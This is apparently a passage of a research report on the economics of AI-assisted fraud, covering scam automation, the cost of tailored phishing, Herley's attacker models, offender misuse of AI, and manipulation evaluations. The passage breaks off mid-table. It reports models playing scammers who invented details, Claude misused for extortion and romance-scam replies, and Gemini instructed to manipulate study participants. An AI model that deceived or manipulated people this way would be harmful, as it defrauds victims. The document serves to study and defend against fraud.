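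Larger studies of AI scam conversations often use models in place of victims. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), models played both scammer and victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for an upfront delivery fee. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, who was either trusting or had one of three levels of wariness. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in a payment.

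That success rate is weak evidence of how people would respond, because the instructions told each buyer what would change their mind. The most suspicious buyer, for example, would pay a seller who seemed traceable. In 16 conversations with that buyer, the model Kimi K3 invented a phone number, and the buyer paid every time. A person might have called the number before paying. The more useful finding is that several models, starting with no information about a particular buyer, worked out what that buyer wanted and supplied it.

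### Why automation relaxes the labour limit

Talking to victims individually takes many workers. Wu (2026) describes a compound of about 197 acres on the Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people. Workers elsewhere in the region send messages for 12 to 16 hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reports that criminals hold hundreds of thousands of people in forced labour to run the scams. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent worked on the first two stages of the scam. The other 13 per cent handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology.

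Language models could raise C, the number of conversations a gang can hold, without more workers, dormitories or guards. If software did all the work of the first two stages, only 13 per cent of the labour would remain. A gang of the same size could then run about 7.7 times as many scams (1 / 0.13), provided that it could find enough new targets and that the remaining work grew in proportion to the number of scams. To grow further, it would have to hire additional senior staff or automate the final stage too. The insiders said that gangs reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

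Running the models now costs little compared with the losses. Squire paid $18.12 for both sides of all 1,200 conversations, or about 1.5 cents each. Most conversations that ended in payment took only three or four turns, so a scam lasting weeks would cost much more. But even a conversation that cost a thousand times as much would come to about $15, compared with a mean reported loss of $118,500 for investment fraud.

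Cost was still the main obstacle when Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI in late 2024 and 2025. The insiders said that trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model, and none described a gang that had fully automated the second stage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Squire's finding, because Squire's conversations were short and took place later, and prices had been falling. Forced labour is also cheap for the gang only because so much of the burden falls on the workers.

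Automating the conversation would also change whom the gangs pursue. They currently drop people with modest savings because a worker's time is better spent on someone richer. Software could keep talking to them, so q, the share of responders worth pursuing, would rise. The average loss per victim might then fall even as total harm grew, and a test based only on the average would not detect the increase.

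Filters that catch repeated spam might do little to stop this. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues that covered the first two stages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 per cent of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 per cent of these dialogues and Google's 2 per cent, though both mainly detect abusive language and flagged none of the tax scams. The researchers judged every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue to be a mistake, such as a friendly joke flagged as harassment. Because each message was harmless on its own, they propose checking how the whole conversation develops, for instance whether sudden intimacy leads to talk of money.

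## When tailoring is worth its cost to an attacker

Tailoring pays when the extra money it brings in exceeds the cost of the research and writing. This long limited it to a few rich or important targets. Software has cut the cost of a tailored email from a few dollars of somebody's time to about three cents, so people with much less to lose are now worth targeting. But sending a generic email to one more person is cheaper still, as long as there are new people to send it to.

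### Competing with a mass attacker

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley writes an attacker's reward as

R(N) = N × Y × V

N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share of them who become victims), and V is the average value taken from each victim. The attacker's profit is the reward, N × Y × V, minus the cost of attacking N people, C(N). In the harm equation, Y corresponds to d × r × s and V roughly to L.

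When an attacker attacks twice as many people, the reward doubles, whatever the type of attack. The cost of a scalable attack hardly rises, so profit more than doubles. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so its cost doubles too and profit only doubles.

The difference in reach can be enormous. Storm's pharmacy campaign sent about 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the spammers only broke even, they also spent $2,800. Someone who devoted an hour to each target, at the American minimum wage, could attack 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs

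Y_t / Y_m ≥ (N_m / N_t) × (V_m / V_t)

where t stands for targeted and m for mass. Suppose the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people. If the targeted attacker's victims are worth 1,000 times as much each, a yield ten times as high is enough. If they are worth the same, the yield has to be 10,000 times as high. Herley sees little hope of that, since a friend's name in *Social Phishing* raised success only 4.5-fold. Mass attackers also flood the market with stolen passwords and infected computers, which lowers their price, while an hour of research costs as much as before.

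The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims worth far more than average. "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," Herley told a conference, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). Such victims can be found only if value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. If everyone has the same amount to steal, or nobody can tell who has more, careful selection is no better than picking names at random. Wealth and fame are concentrated and often visible. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 per cent, which looks too low, but his argument depends only on the share being small.

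A mass sender could also personalise every message, but this pays only if the added cost per message is less than the increase in yield times V. Storm's pharmacy emails earned about $0.000008 each, so even a 4.5-fold yield would have added less than $0.00003 per email. An AI-tailored email at three cents costs about 1,000 times that, so pill spam is still not worth personalising.

Florêncio and Herley give another example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. At three cents each, a million searches would cost $30,000, which makes that conclusion less obvious. But software would still have to find the names, and staff pages rarely mention employees' dogs.

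### Why an implausible message can pay best

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley considers the cost of pursuing people who never pay. Some people are viable, meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain G. An attack on anyone else loses its cost, C. If v is the share of the population that is viable, attacking everybody is profitable only when

v > C / (G + C)

If 1 per cent of people are viable, for instance, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

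When attacking everybody would lose money, the attacker has to choose people by unreliable outward signs, such as their job or where they live. In one of Herley's examples, ranking people by these signs puts a viable person above a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 82 per cent of the viable people and 18 per cent of the rest. If one in 100 is viable, those shares fall to 34 per cent and 1.3 per cent. The number of victims then falls 24-fold and, on the same figures, profit falls about 32-fold, although viable people are only ten times rarer.

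Very rare victims are even harder to pick out. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley imagines an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when only one person in 10,000 is viable. The attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among viable people as among everyone else. Mammography has had decades of research, yet a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

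Cheaper tailoring can make it profitable to target people at random. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and a success brings in $400, so the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to three cents, one success in about 13,000 is enough. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the attacker can then pick people at random and still make about a cent per person on average.

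A low cost per attempt also lets a beginner afford a long run of failures. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 all fail. Those attempts would cost $20,000 at $20 each, but only $30 at three cents each.

The scam in Herley's title offers a share of a fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. On a website that collects such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named a different West African country, even though many people associate Nigeria with exactly this fraud. The emails cost almost nothing to send, and the time-consuming work starts when somebody replies. A fraudster therefore most needs to avoid people who would reply, take up days of work and then back out, and an absurd story puts most of them off at the start. With a more believable story, the fraudster would find more victims but, in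 Herley's view, make less money.

The next table shows this with invented figures for two versions of an email, each sent to the same number of people. Every victim pays $2,000.

| | Believable story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Victims | 20 | 10 |
| Takings | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of labour | −$160,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $0.20 of computing | $38,000 | $19,900 |

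The absurd story is more profitable when people answer the replies, and the believable one is more profitable when software does it cheaply. The two are equally profitable when answering a reply costs about $2.10. If language models take over the conversation, fraudsters have less reason to put doubtful people off, and opening messages may become more believable even without personal detail. This would also weaken scam-baiting, in which volunteers pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time. Herley suggests doing this deliberately and in volume, but a wasted reply matters much less to a fraudster when it costs 20 cents than when it costs $20.

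Herley inferred all this from a model. The paper has no data on how much scammers earned with different wordings, so it remains possible that many of them copied an old script.

### What an extra click costs

The Braunschweig experiment allows a direct comparison of human and automated tailoring among people who all had public information online. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 profiles and emails: $20 on web searches and $100 on roughly 50 hours of a graphics processor, assuming it rents for $2 an hour. The human emails took seven minutes each, costed in the table at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

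| | Tailored by AI | Tailored by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $120 / 4,010 = $0.03 | $20 × 7/60 = $2.33 |
| Click rate | 330 / 3,177 = 10.4% | 24 / 99 = 24.2% |
| Click rate of generic emails | 32 / 547 = 5.9% | 32 / 547 = 5.9% |
| Extra clicks per 100 emails | 4.5 | 18.4 |
| Cost per extra click | $0.66 | $12.70 |
| 95% confidence interval | $0.44 to $1.30 | $9 to $24 |

The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the click rates. Counting emails sent instead of emails delivered barely changes the AI figure, which becomes $0.65.

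The writer's wage matters a great deal. The person who wrote the emails was a senior security researcher, whose time would cost well over $20 an hour. A writer who did equally well would have to work for about $1 an hour to match the software on cost. That may be realistic in a compound that runs on forced labour, if its workers can write as persuasively.

For an attacker who already has the software, replacing an AI-tailored email with a human-tailored one costs another $2.30. Doing so adds about 14 clicks per 100 emails, so each additional click costs $16.60. Human effort makes sense only if a click is worth more than that to the attacker.

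These figures leave out the cost of building the software. If building it cost $5,000, an invented figure, and the attacker used it only on these 4,010 people, the cost per extra click would rise to $28, compared with $0.77 if the attacker used it on a million people. The saving from automation therefore depends partly on how many people the attacker targets. The figures also leave out the cost of getting email addresses, getting past spam filters and turning stolen access into money.

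A rough estimate of a click's value shows how much the last of these matters. If 7.42 per cent of visits lead to fraud, which is Oest and colleagues' minimum, and each victim loses the invented $400, a click would cause about $30 of losses. AI tailoring would then pay if the thief kept more than 2.2 per cent of the stolen money, while human tailoring would pay only if the thief kept more than 43 per cent. This assumes that people who click only because of the tailoring are as likely as the others to go on to lose money.

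### Fixed and open pools of targets

Paying $0.66 for another click makes sense only if the attacker has no cheaper way to get one. If the target is one company, the attacker runs out of new recipients once everyone on the staff has received the generic email. The attacker can email the same people again, but every round gives them another chance to notice and warn their colleagues.

Among the 4,010 people with public information in Braunschweig, a generic email to everyone would have produced about 214 clicks, and AI-tailored emails about 400. Tailoring would have cost the attacker $120 and added about 186 clicks. Sending the generic email more widely could not have supplied those clicks, because everyone in the group would already have received it. The extra clicks might not help the attacker much, though, because 214 are probably already enough to get one working password.

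Tailoring makes more difference in a small group. Suppose an attacker emails the ten people in a finance department, and they click independently and as often as the university's staff. The chance that at least one clicks is 45 per cent with a generic email, 67 per cent with AI tailoring and 94 per cent with human tailoring. AI tailoring costs 30 cents for the whole department and human tailoring costs $23. The average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025 was $123,000, so an attacker seeking a payment of that size would readily spend the $23. Human tailoring is still worthwhile against a target like a finance department, where value is visible and concentrated, even though software is cheaper.

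After a click, an attack still has to get past the company's other defences. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n defences, each of which fails with probability p. An attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so one more defence multiplies an attacker's chances by p. When p is 0.43, an extra defence cancels a 2.3-fold increase in attempts. By the same arithmetic, a new defence that stops 44 per cent of whatever reaches it would cancel the 1.8-fold gain from AI tailoring. The model has no field data to support it, and it treats defences as independent, although one stolen administrator's password could disable several of them together.

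An attacker who will take anyone's money can target anyone, and generic email is then far cheaper than tailoring. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails in 2008, so $0.66 would have paid for about 8,000. If those had been delivered and clicked at the same rates as the generic emails in Braunschweig, they would have produced about 480 clicks instead of one. The price is old and delivery was very poor, but even at 100 times that price, $0.66 would have bought nearly five clicks.

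Tailoring becomes a better use of an attacker's money than volume once it costs more than about 3.9 cents to send a generic email to someone new. This is because three cents spent on tailoring adds 0.045 clicks, while one more generic email adds 0.059. New recipients can become that expensive when the pool of potential victims is smaller than it looks, for example if a scam works only on customers of one regional bank and the attacker has already emailed all of them.

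Filters can also make generic email expensive, but this makes tailoring more worthwhile only if tailored emails get through more often. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of both kinds, the cost per click of generic email and the cost of each extra click from tailoring both rise a hundredfold. Varied wording may help emails get through, but the sender can vary it without paying for research on each recipient. In Braunschweig, writing the emails took 11 of the 50 hours of computing and cost about half a cent per email, while collecting and summarising information about the recipients took almost 30 hours.

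### Scale and efficacy together

In 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that using AI to automate attacks would ease the trade-off between their scale and efficacy, and lead to more spear phishing. Software could not then write a convincing email to a stranger.

Heiding and colleagues took the forecast further in their 2024 article. They reported that language models could automate the whole phishing process and cut its cost by more than 95 per cent, and they expected both the quantity and the quality of phishing to rise. The Braunschweig figures support the saving, since a fall from $2.33 to three cents is nearly 99 per cent. But three cents is still about 375 times the old price of sending a spam email, so the figures don't support the article's claim that personalised emails would cost no more than mass ones.

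The evidence on quality is also mixed. In the experiment the 2024 article describes, 37 per cent of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and 74 per cent on emails written by human experts. In a later experiment with a newer model, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found almost no difference between AI and experts, but the groups were very small. In Braunschweig, the software's emails got less than half as many clicks as the human writer's, and Czybik and colleagues describe AI-tailored phishing as a "middle ground" between mass mailing and elaborate attacks. So far AI has eased the trade-off but not ended it. Better and cheaper models could narrow the remaining gaps in quality and cost.

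Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, remark that Herley's case against personalising mass attacks may no longer hold now that AI can do the work. Their paper is about voting systems and does not test this. AI tailoring is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because at three cents per person the total cost doubles when the number of people doubles. But that cost need not deter an attacker if it is small enough compared with the gain. The definition was a useful guide in 2010 because per-person effort then meant human labour.

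Tailoring can also raise the loss per victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Ordinary ransomware treats all victims the same way, locking their files even if they have backups. A language model could instead read each victim's messages and photographs and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

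To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, one person at a time. These emails have been public for years. Without any hint of what to look for, the model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague by combining clues from many messages, such as talk of groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another.

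Processing all 150 people's emails would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total was $3,000, that is $20 per person, but $3,000 to find the one affair. The average extortion complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $1,370, so a blackmailer who found only one such secret would probably have lost money. At a hundredth of the price, finding the affair would cost $30. Carlini and colleagues accept that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and they expect prices to fall. On a simpler task, finding passwords in the same emails, GPT-4o mini was more accurate than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

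The test covered only finding the secret, so it doesn't show how many people would pay. Carlini, quoted in Willison (2025), considers it very likely that everybody has something they could be blackmailed over. But some victims would still go to the police, or refuse to pay because they expected another demand.

In Herley's 2012 example, splitting one large group of vulnerable people into 20 small groups, each open to a different attack, cut the number of victims 17-fold, because each small group was a poor opportunity on its own. If Carlini is right, people will lose the protection this variety gives them. Secrets are about as varied as vulnerabilities can be, and a person or a conventional program would have to look for each kind separately, while a language model can look for all of them in one pass.

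### Cashing out and competition

Cheap tailoring does not help much if the attacker can't collect the money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and send them on by a method that banks cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. A gang with 50 mules, each good for two transfers, can empty at most 100 accounts. If generic emails already bring it 100 working passwords, it gains nothing by tailoring the emails.

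This shortage also keeps the price of stolen logins low. According to anecdotal reports that Herley cites, sellers asked for less than one cent per dollar in the account. That is less than the 2.2 per cent that AI tailoring needs in the rough estimate above, so even at three cents an email, tailoring could lose money for anyone who steals passwords only to sell them. Herley judged that most passwords for other kinds of account were worth nothing. If so, a language model may not have been worth using to search the Enron emails for passwords. It found twice as many as a conventional tool, but Carlini and colleagues calculate that a password had to sell for more than $0.40 to justify the model's higher cost.

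Herley wrote before cryptocurrency was a common way to pay fraudsters, and the argument is weaker where victims send the money themselves. People reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, which suggests that a lack of money mules did not hold back the gangs behind it much. Password theft and scams that persuade victims to pay need separate estimates of what tailoring is worth, because an improvement that is almost worthless for stealing passwords could be very profitable for persuading victims.

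Competition is the other limit. In a talk abstract on TV Worldwide's site, Herley notes that independent attackers go after the same victims and reduce each other's returns. They can all use software that tailors emails for three cents, so none is likely to keep an advantage from it for long.

Competition limits profit more than it limits harm. If ten gangs send tailored emails to the same company, each may earn less than a single gang would, but the staff face ten times as many attempts and may well lose more in total. A shortage of money mules helps victims more than competition does, because a bank can often return money that has not yet left the system. Banks that make cashing out harder therefore protect people from both tailored and generic phishing, whereas a fall in attackers' profits may only mean there are more attackers.

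## How offenders have used AI so far

Offenders have mostly used AI to write cleaner English and to produce many versions of the same message. In the largest study of real malicious email, language models wrote about half of the spam but only about one in seven attempts at business email compromise, where tailoring pays best. Offenders also use AI to translate and hold conversations. There are fewer well-documented cases of scammers using AI to research individual strangers before contacting them.

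### Half of spam, a seventh of business email compromise

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda Networks had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a particular email, so the researchers measured how often their AI-text detectors were wrong. They assumed that people had written almost all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could therefore estimate each detector's false-alarm rate from the share of those emails it labelled as AI-written. They also generated AI emails to test how well the detectors recognised them.

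All three detection methods showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The most precise method estimated that AI wrote at least 51 per cent of spam and at least 14 per cent of business email compromise messages in April 2025.

The researchers call these estimates conservative. Suppose a detector flags a share a of all emails, including a share f of those written by people and a share t of those written by AI. The true AI-written share is then

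p = (a − f) / (t − f)

As an invented example, if the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written emails (f) and correctly flagged 90 per cent of AI-written ones (t), the true AI-written shares would be 56 per cent of spam and 15 per cent of business email compromise. Both are higher than the flagged shares because the detector would miss more AI-written emails than the number of human-written ones it wrongly flagged.

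The method's weakness is that people may write differently now than they did in 2022, for instance because they have picked up phrases from chatbots. If that raised the false-alarm rate, f, to 5 per cent, the estimate for spam would fall only from 56 to 54 per cent. The estimate for business email compromise would fall from 15 to 11 per cent, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged emails when AI emails are rare.

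The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps some emails get past filters, the sample leaves out the ones AI helped most.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) measures the share of spam written by AI. That share doesn't support the study's claim that AI is helping to "swamp inboxes with spam", because an increase in reach would show up in the total volume of spam. AI could write half of all spam without anyone sending more messages, if spammers stopped writing the text themselves.

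AI has spread more slowly in business email compromise than in spam. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, says in Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* that these emails need more careful tuning to the victim's context. This would suggest that offenders did not yet trust AI with tailoring, or did not need its help. But a fraudster who sends 20 emails a week also saves little time by automating them, and a two-line payment request gives a detector very little text to classify. The gap between 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise is therefore only weak evidence that the models tailored badly.

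Some reported figures are much higher. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that Kaseya, a software company, cited industry research in which 83 per cent of phishing emails and 40 per cent of business email compromise attacks used AI "in some way". That wording could cover anything from correcting punctuation to fully automating a campaign. Phishing is a narrower category than spam, so the 83 and 51 per cent figures could both be right. But there is no good way to check the higher figure without a published false-alarm rate.

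### Better written and more varied

The AI-written emails in the Barracuda data were more formal than the human ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but they were not significantly more urgent. Lead researcher Wei Hao concludes that attackers mostly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have kept their old strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

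None of these measures directly tests tailoring, because an email can be formal, correct and calm whether or not it mentions the recipient's current project. But the published examples of AI-written spam look like rewordings of one another, as they would if a sender sent versions of one story to many people.

Barracuda suggests that attackers are testing these variants against each other, as advertisers do, to find out which ones get past defences and attract clicks. Wang's article lists this as an established finding. The text of the messages alone can't establish it, because a sender trying only to avoid filters that match repeated wording would produce the same variants. To show that attackers were running tests, researchers would need evidence that the attackers recorded the results and then sent more of the most successful version. In an interview for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein,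 2025), Hao named evading filters and reducing errors as the main uses of AI.

Machine-written prose did not seem to raise clicks by itself in Braunschweig, but better English may still help offenders who don't speak the language well. Most recipients in the Barracuda data were in countries where English is widely spoken, while many offenders are in countries where it isn't. Fluent translation lets a gang plausibly write to more people, even if it never makes an individual message more persuasive. The study could not distinguish translated emails from polished ones, because both are in fluent English.

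A separate comparison found little personal detail in real phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used several language models to classify 6,000 emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reported phishing. The models labelled 3,937 of them (65.6 per cent) as spear phishing, and disagreed with two human reviewers on only two of the 200 emails checked. Yet the real spear-phishing emails scored 8.6 per cent on personalisation, while emails that language models had written from people's social media posts scored between 75 and 92 per cent.

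The label was clearly loose, since Barracuda puts the share of spear phishing at only 0.1 per cent. The score of 8.6 per cent is more informative than either share, and suggests that offenders tailored far less than the technology allowed, even in emails that looked targeted.

The comparison is biased because people report only the emails they recognise as phishing, and the best-tailored ones may be the hardest to recognise. Some of the emails from 2023 onwards may also be AI-written, so the real emails may not be a purely human baseline.

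### Cases from the AI companies

Unlike email researchers, AI companies can see what a scammer asked the model to do. Their 2025 reports include examples of most of the possible uses.

In June 2025, OpenAI described a job scam that appeared to be run from Cambodia. The operators used ChatGPT to write short recruitment messages in languages including English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The messages offered high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts, and the operators later asked recruits for money. ChatGPT let the operators reach more people but did almost nothing to personalise the messages, since the same offer could go to anyone.

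Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write replies. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Anthropic's model Claude for its emotional intelligence. A person still ran each scam but could now sound fluent and attentive in a foreign language. As in other romance scams, the victims supplied the personal details.

The clearest case of tailoring, from the same Anthropic report, was extortion. One criminal used Claude to break into computer systems and steal data from at least 17 organisations. The model then analysed the victims' finances to help set the ransom and wrote a separate demand for each, some for more than $500,000. This tailoring came after the break-in and was meant to raise the loss per victim. Carlini and colleagues had predicted attacks of this general kind.

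In August 2025, Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign that sent fake file-sharing notices. The attached file contained code that a language model had probably written to hide what the file did. The notices themselves were generic, so the AI's role was to help them get past security software.

Google's January 2025 report on misuse of its Gemini models dealt mainly with government-backed hackers and propagandists, not ordinary scammers. It found that these groups used the models for research, fixing code, and writing and translating content. They worked faster as a result, but Google saw no new kinds of attack.

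These cases show that offenders have used AI in these ways, but not how often. The companies can report only what they detect on their own services, and they probably choose the more striking cases to publish. They have no record of offenders who run an open model on a private computer, as the Braunschweig researchers did. The reports also seldom show how much money the AI brought in. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them, but that compares numbers of uses, not the harm prevented and caused.

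Payment records hint that people were still doing much of the work in romance-baiting. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that since about 2022, the cryptocurrency flowing into these scams has dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven, who works for the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, argues from this pattern that the scams depend on people in East and Southeast Asia. Fully automated conversations could continue through the holiday. But the drop could also come from time off among the senior staff who collect the money or the launderers who move it, so it doesn't rule out automation in the earlier stages.

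### The FBI's first count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 (2.2 per cent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of all losses). The FBI adds the label "AI related" to a complaint's ordinary crime type, so the losses for investment fraud, romance fraud and other crime types already include the $893 million. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

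The count covers complaints that refer to AI, so it depends on how often offenders use AI and how often victims notice and mention it. If offenders used AI in half of all the crimes reported to the FBI and one in 23 victims of those AI-assisted crimes mentioned it, the FBI would count about 2.2 per cent of complaints as AI-related. It would get the same result if offenders used AI in 4.4 per cent of crimes and half of those victims mentioned it.

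Most victims probably cannot tell that a language model wrote an email, whereas a fake video of a celebrity is easier to recognise afterwards. The count therefore probably misses the polishing and rewording that dominated the Barracuda data. iTnews reports that the FBI thinks the figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling".

The $632 million total may not even be a minimum for AI-assisted fraud, because some complaints may mention AI when the offender used none. For example, a fake investment platform might claim to trade with AI, and a victim who repeated that claim could add a large loss to the total. A victim's reference to AI does not confirm that anyone used it, although iTnews describes the total as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

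The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,300 in the rest. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses and 41 per cent of losses overall, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles the damage. A fair test would compare investment frauds that used AI with otherwise similar ones that did not.

The same problem will affect comparisons between years. If the FBI's figure doubles in 2026, offenders may be using AI more, or victims may have become more likely to suspect it. The figure also combines every use of AI, so a scammer who translated one text for a million people and one who cloned a single grandchild's voice would add to the same total.

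### Is AI fraud 4.5 times as profitable?

INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud was "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The number probably comes from Chainalysis, which gave the same ratio two months earlier in Burns Koven's testimony to a US Senate committee.

Chainalysis looked for scams that had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese AI vendors, many of them on Telegram. These vendors sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Chainalysis then compared the scams that had paid them with all the others it tracked.

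| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The figures are for revenue, not profit. An operation that takes in 4.5 times as much money may also have 4.5 times as many staff to pay, and the testimony contains no information about costs.

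The comparison also does not show that AI caused the higher revenue, because large operations may be more likely to buy AI. In an invented example, 100 large gangs take $5 million each and 900 small gangs take $500,000 each, and AI makes no difference to anyone's income. If 60 of the large gangs and 45 of the small ones buy AI, the buyers take an average of $3.1 million and the others $700,000. The ratio is 4.4, almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

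The method may also favour large operations, because a gang that makes many payments gives investigators more chances to spot one to an AI vendor. But many scammers buy AI by ordinary means such as a card, and Chainalysis counts them among the scams without a visible link. That would make any real effect of AI look smaller than it is. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

Two other ratios in the testimony make it hard to attribute the ratio of 4.5 to the tool itself. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake web pages and related software, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. These ratios probably arise because professionals buy such things and amateurs do not, since a batch of accounts is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income 238-fold.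 If so, the same difference between scammers could account for the ratio of 4.5.

Burns Koven takes the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes them more persuasive. The data fit the first idea better. Dividing revenue per day by transfers per day gives about $138 per transfer for the scams linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. The calculation is crude because it divides a median by an average and one victim may pay several times. Still, whatever AI contributed, almost all of the difference in daily revenue seems to come from the number of payments rather than their size.

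This ratio is easy to confuse with the one between the 54 and 12 per cent click rates that Heiding and colleagues measured, which is also 4.5. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 repeated those rates and described AI-automated phishing as 4.5 times as effective. The match is a coincidence, and neither ratio is evidence for the other, because one compares clicks in an experiment with 101 people and the other compares revenue from real scams.

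Heiding and colleagues also calculate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. This estimate comes from an economic model, not from attackers' observed profits.

### Growth figures from security companies

Companies that sell fraud protection often report large growth in the number of scams they detect. That number depends on how many attempts their customers face and what share the company catches. Detections can double because scammers became twice as active, or because the company gained customers, improved its software or started counting a new kind of scam. Even if attempts did double, that would not show that AI was the reason.

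Chainalysis reports that impersonation scams grew by 1,400 per cent in 2025, while its total for all cryptocurrency scams rose much less. By January 2026 the company had identified $14 billion for 2025 and expected to reach $17 billion as it traced more payments. The total in each of the previous few years was above $12 billion. A category can grow this quickly without much effect on the total if it starts small, or if investigators get better at recognising it.

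One of the largest recent campaigns also shows that mass fraud can grow without a clear contribution from AI. In 2025, a Chinese criminal network sent millions of Americans text messages that claimed to come from the road-toll service E-ZPass. According to Burns Koven's testimony, the network used Lighthouse, a phishing kit with hundreds of website templates and features for avoiding detection. Within 20 days, criminals used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites, which attracted well over a million potential victims in at least 121 countries. Burns Koven does not mention AI in describing the campaign. A toll notice can seem plausible to a driver without any personal details, and the kit made it easy to replace each website once defenders had blocked it.

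## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would enable serious harm. Published tests of manipulation and phishing mostly measure how people respond once they are talking to a model or reading its message. These tests provide little evidence about how many people an offender could reach, how much each victim would lose or how much each success would cost the offender. A model could score poorly on them and still add substantially to fraud losses.

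### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and distinguish it from persuasion by facts and sound arguments.

Participants first gave their view, on a scale from 0 to 100, of a public policy, two investment funds or two dietary supplements. About a third then read static cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which followed secret instructions to push them towards one side. The instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive people or invent information with the other half.

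Participants could then act on their view. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus of about $1 on their chosen investments. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the health experiments, they could get a consultation with a health adviser and a trial of the supplement in exchange for part of the bonus. The funds, charities and supplements were invented.

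The table shows where people who talked to the model changed more than people who read the cards.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
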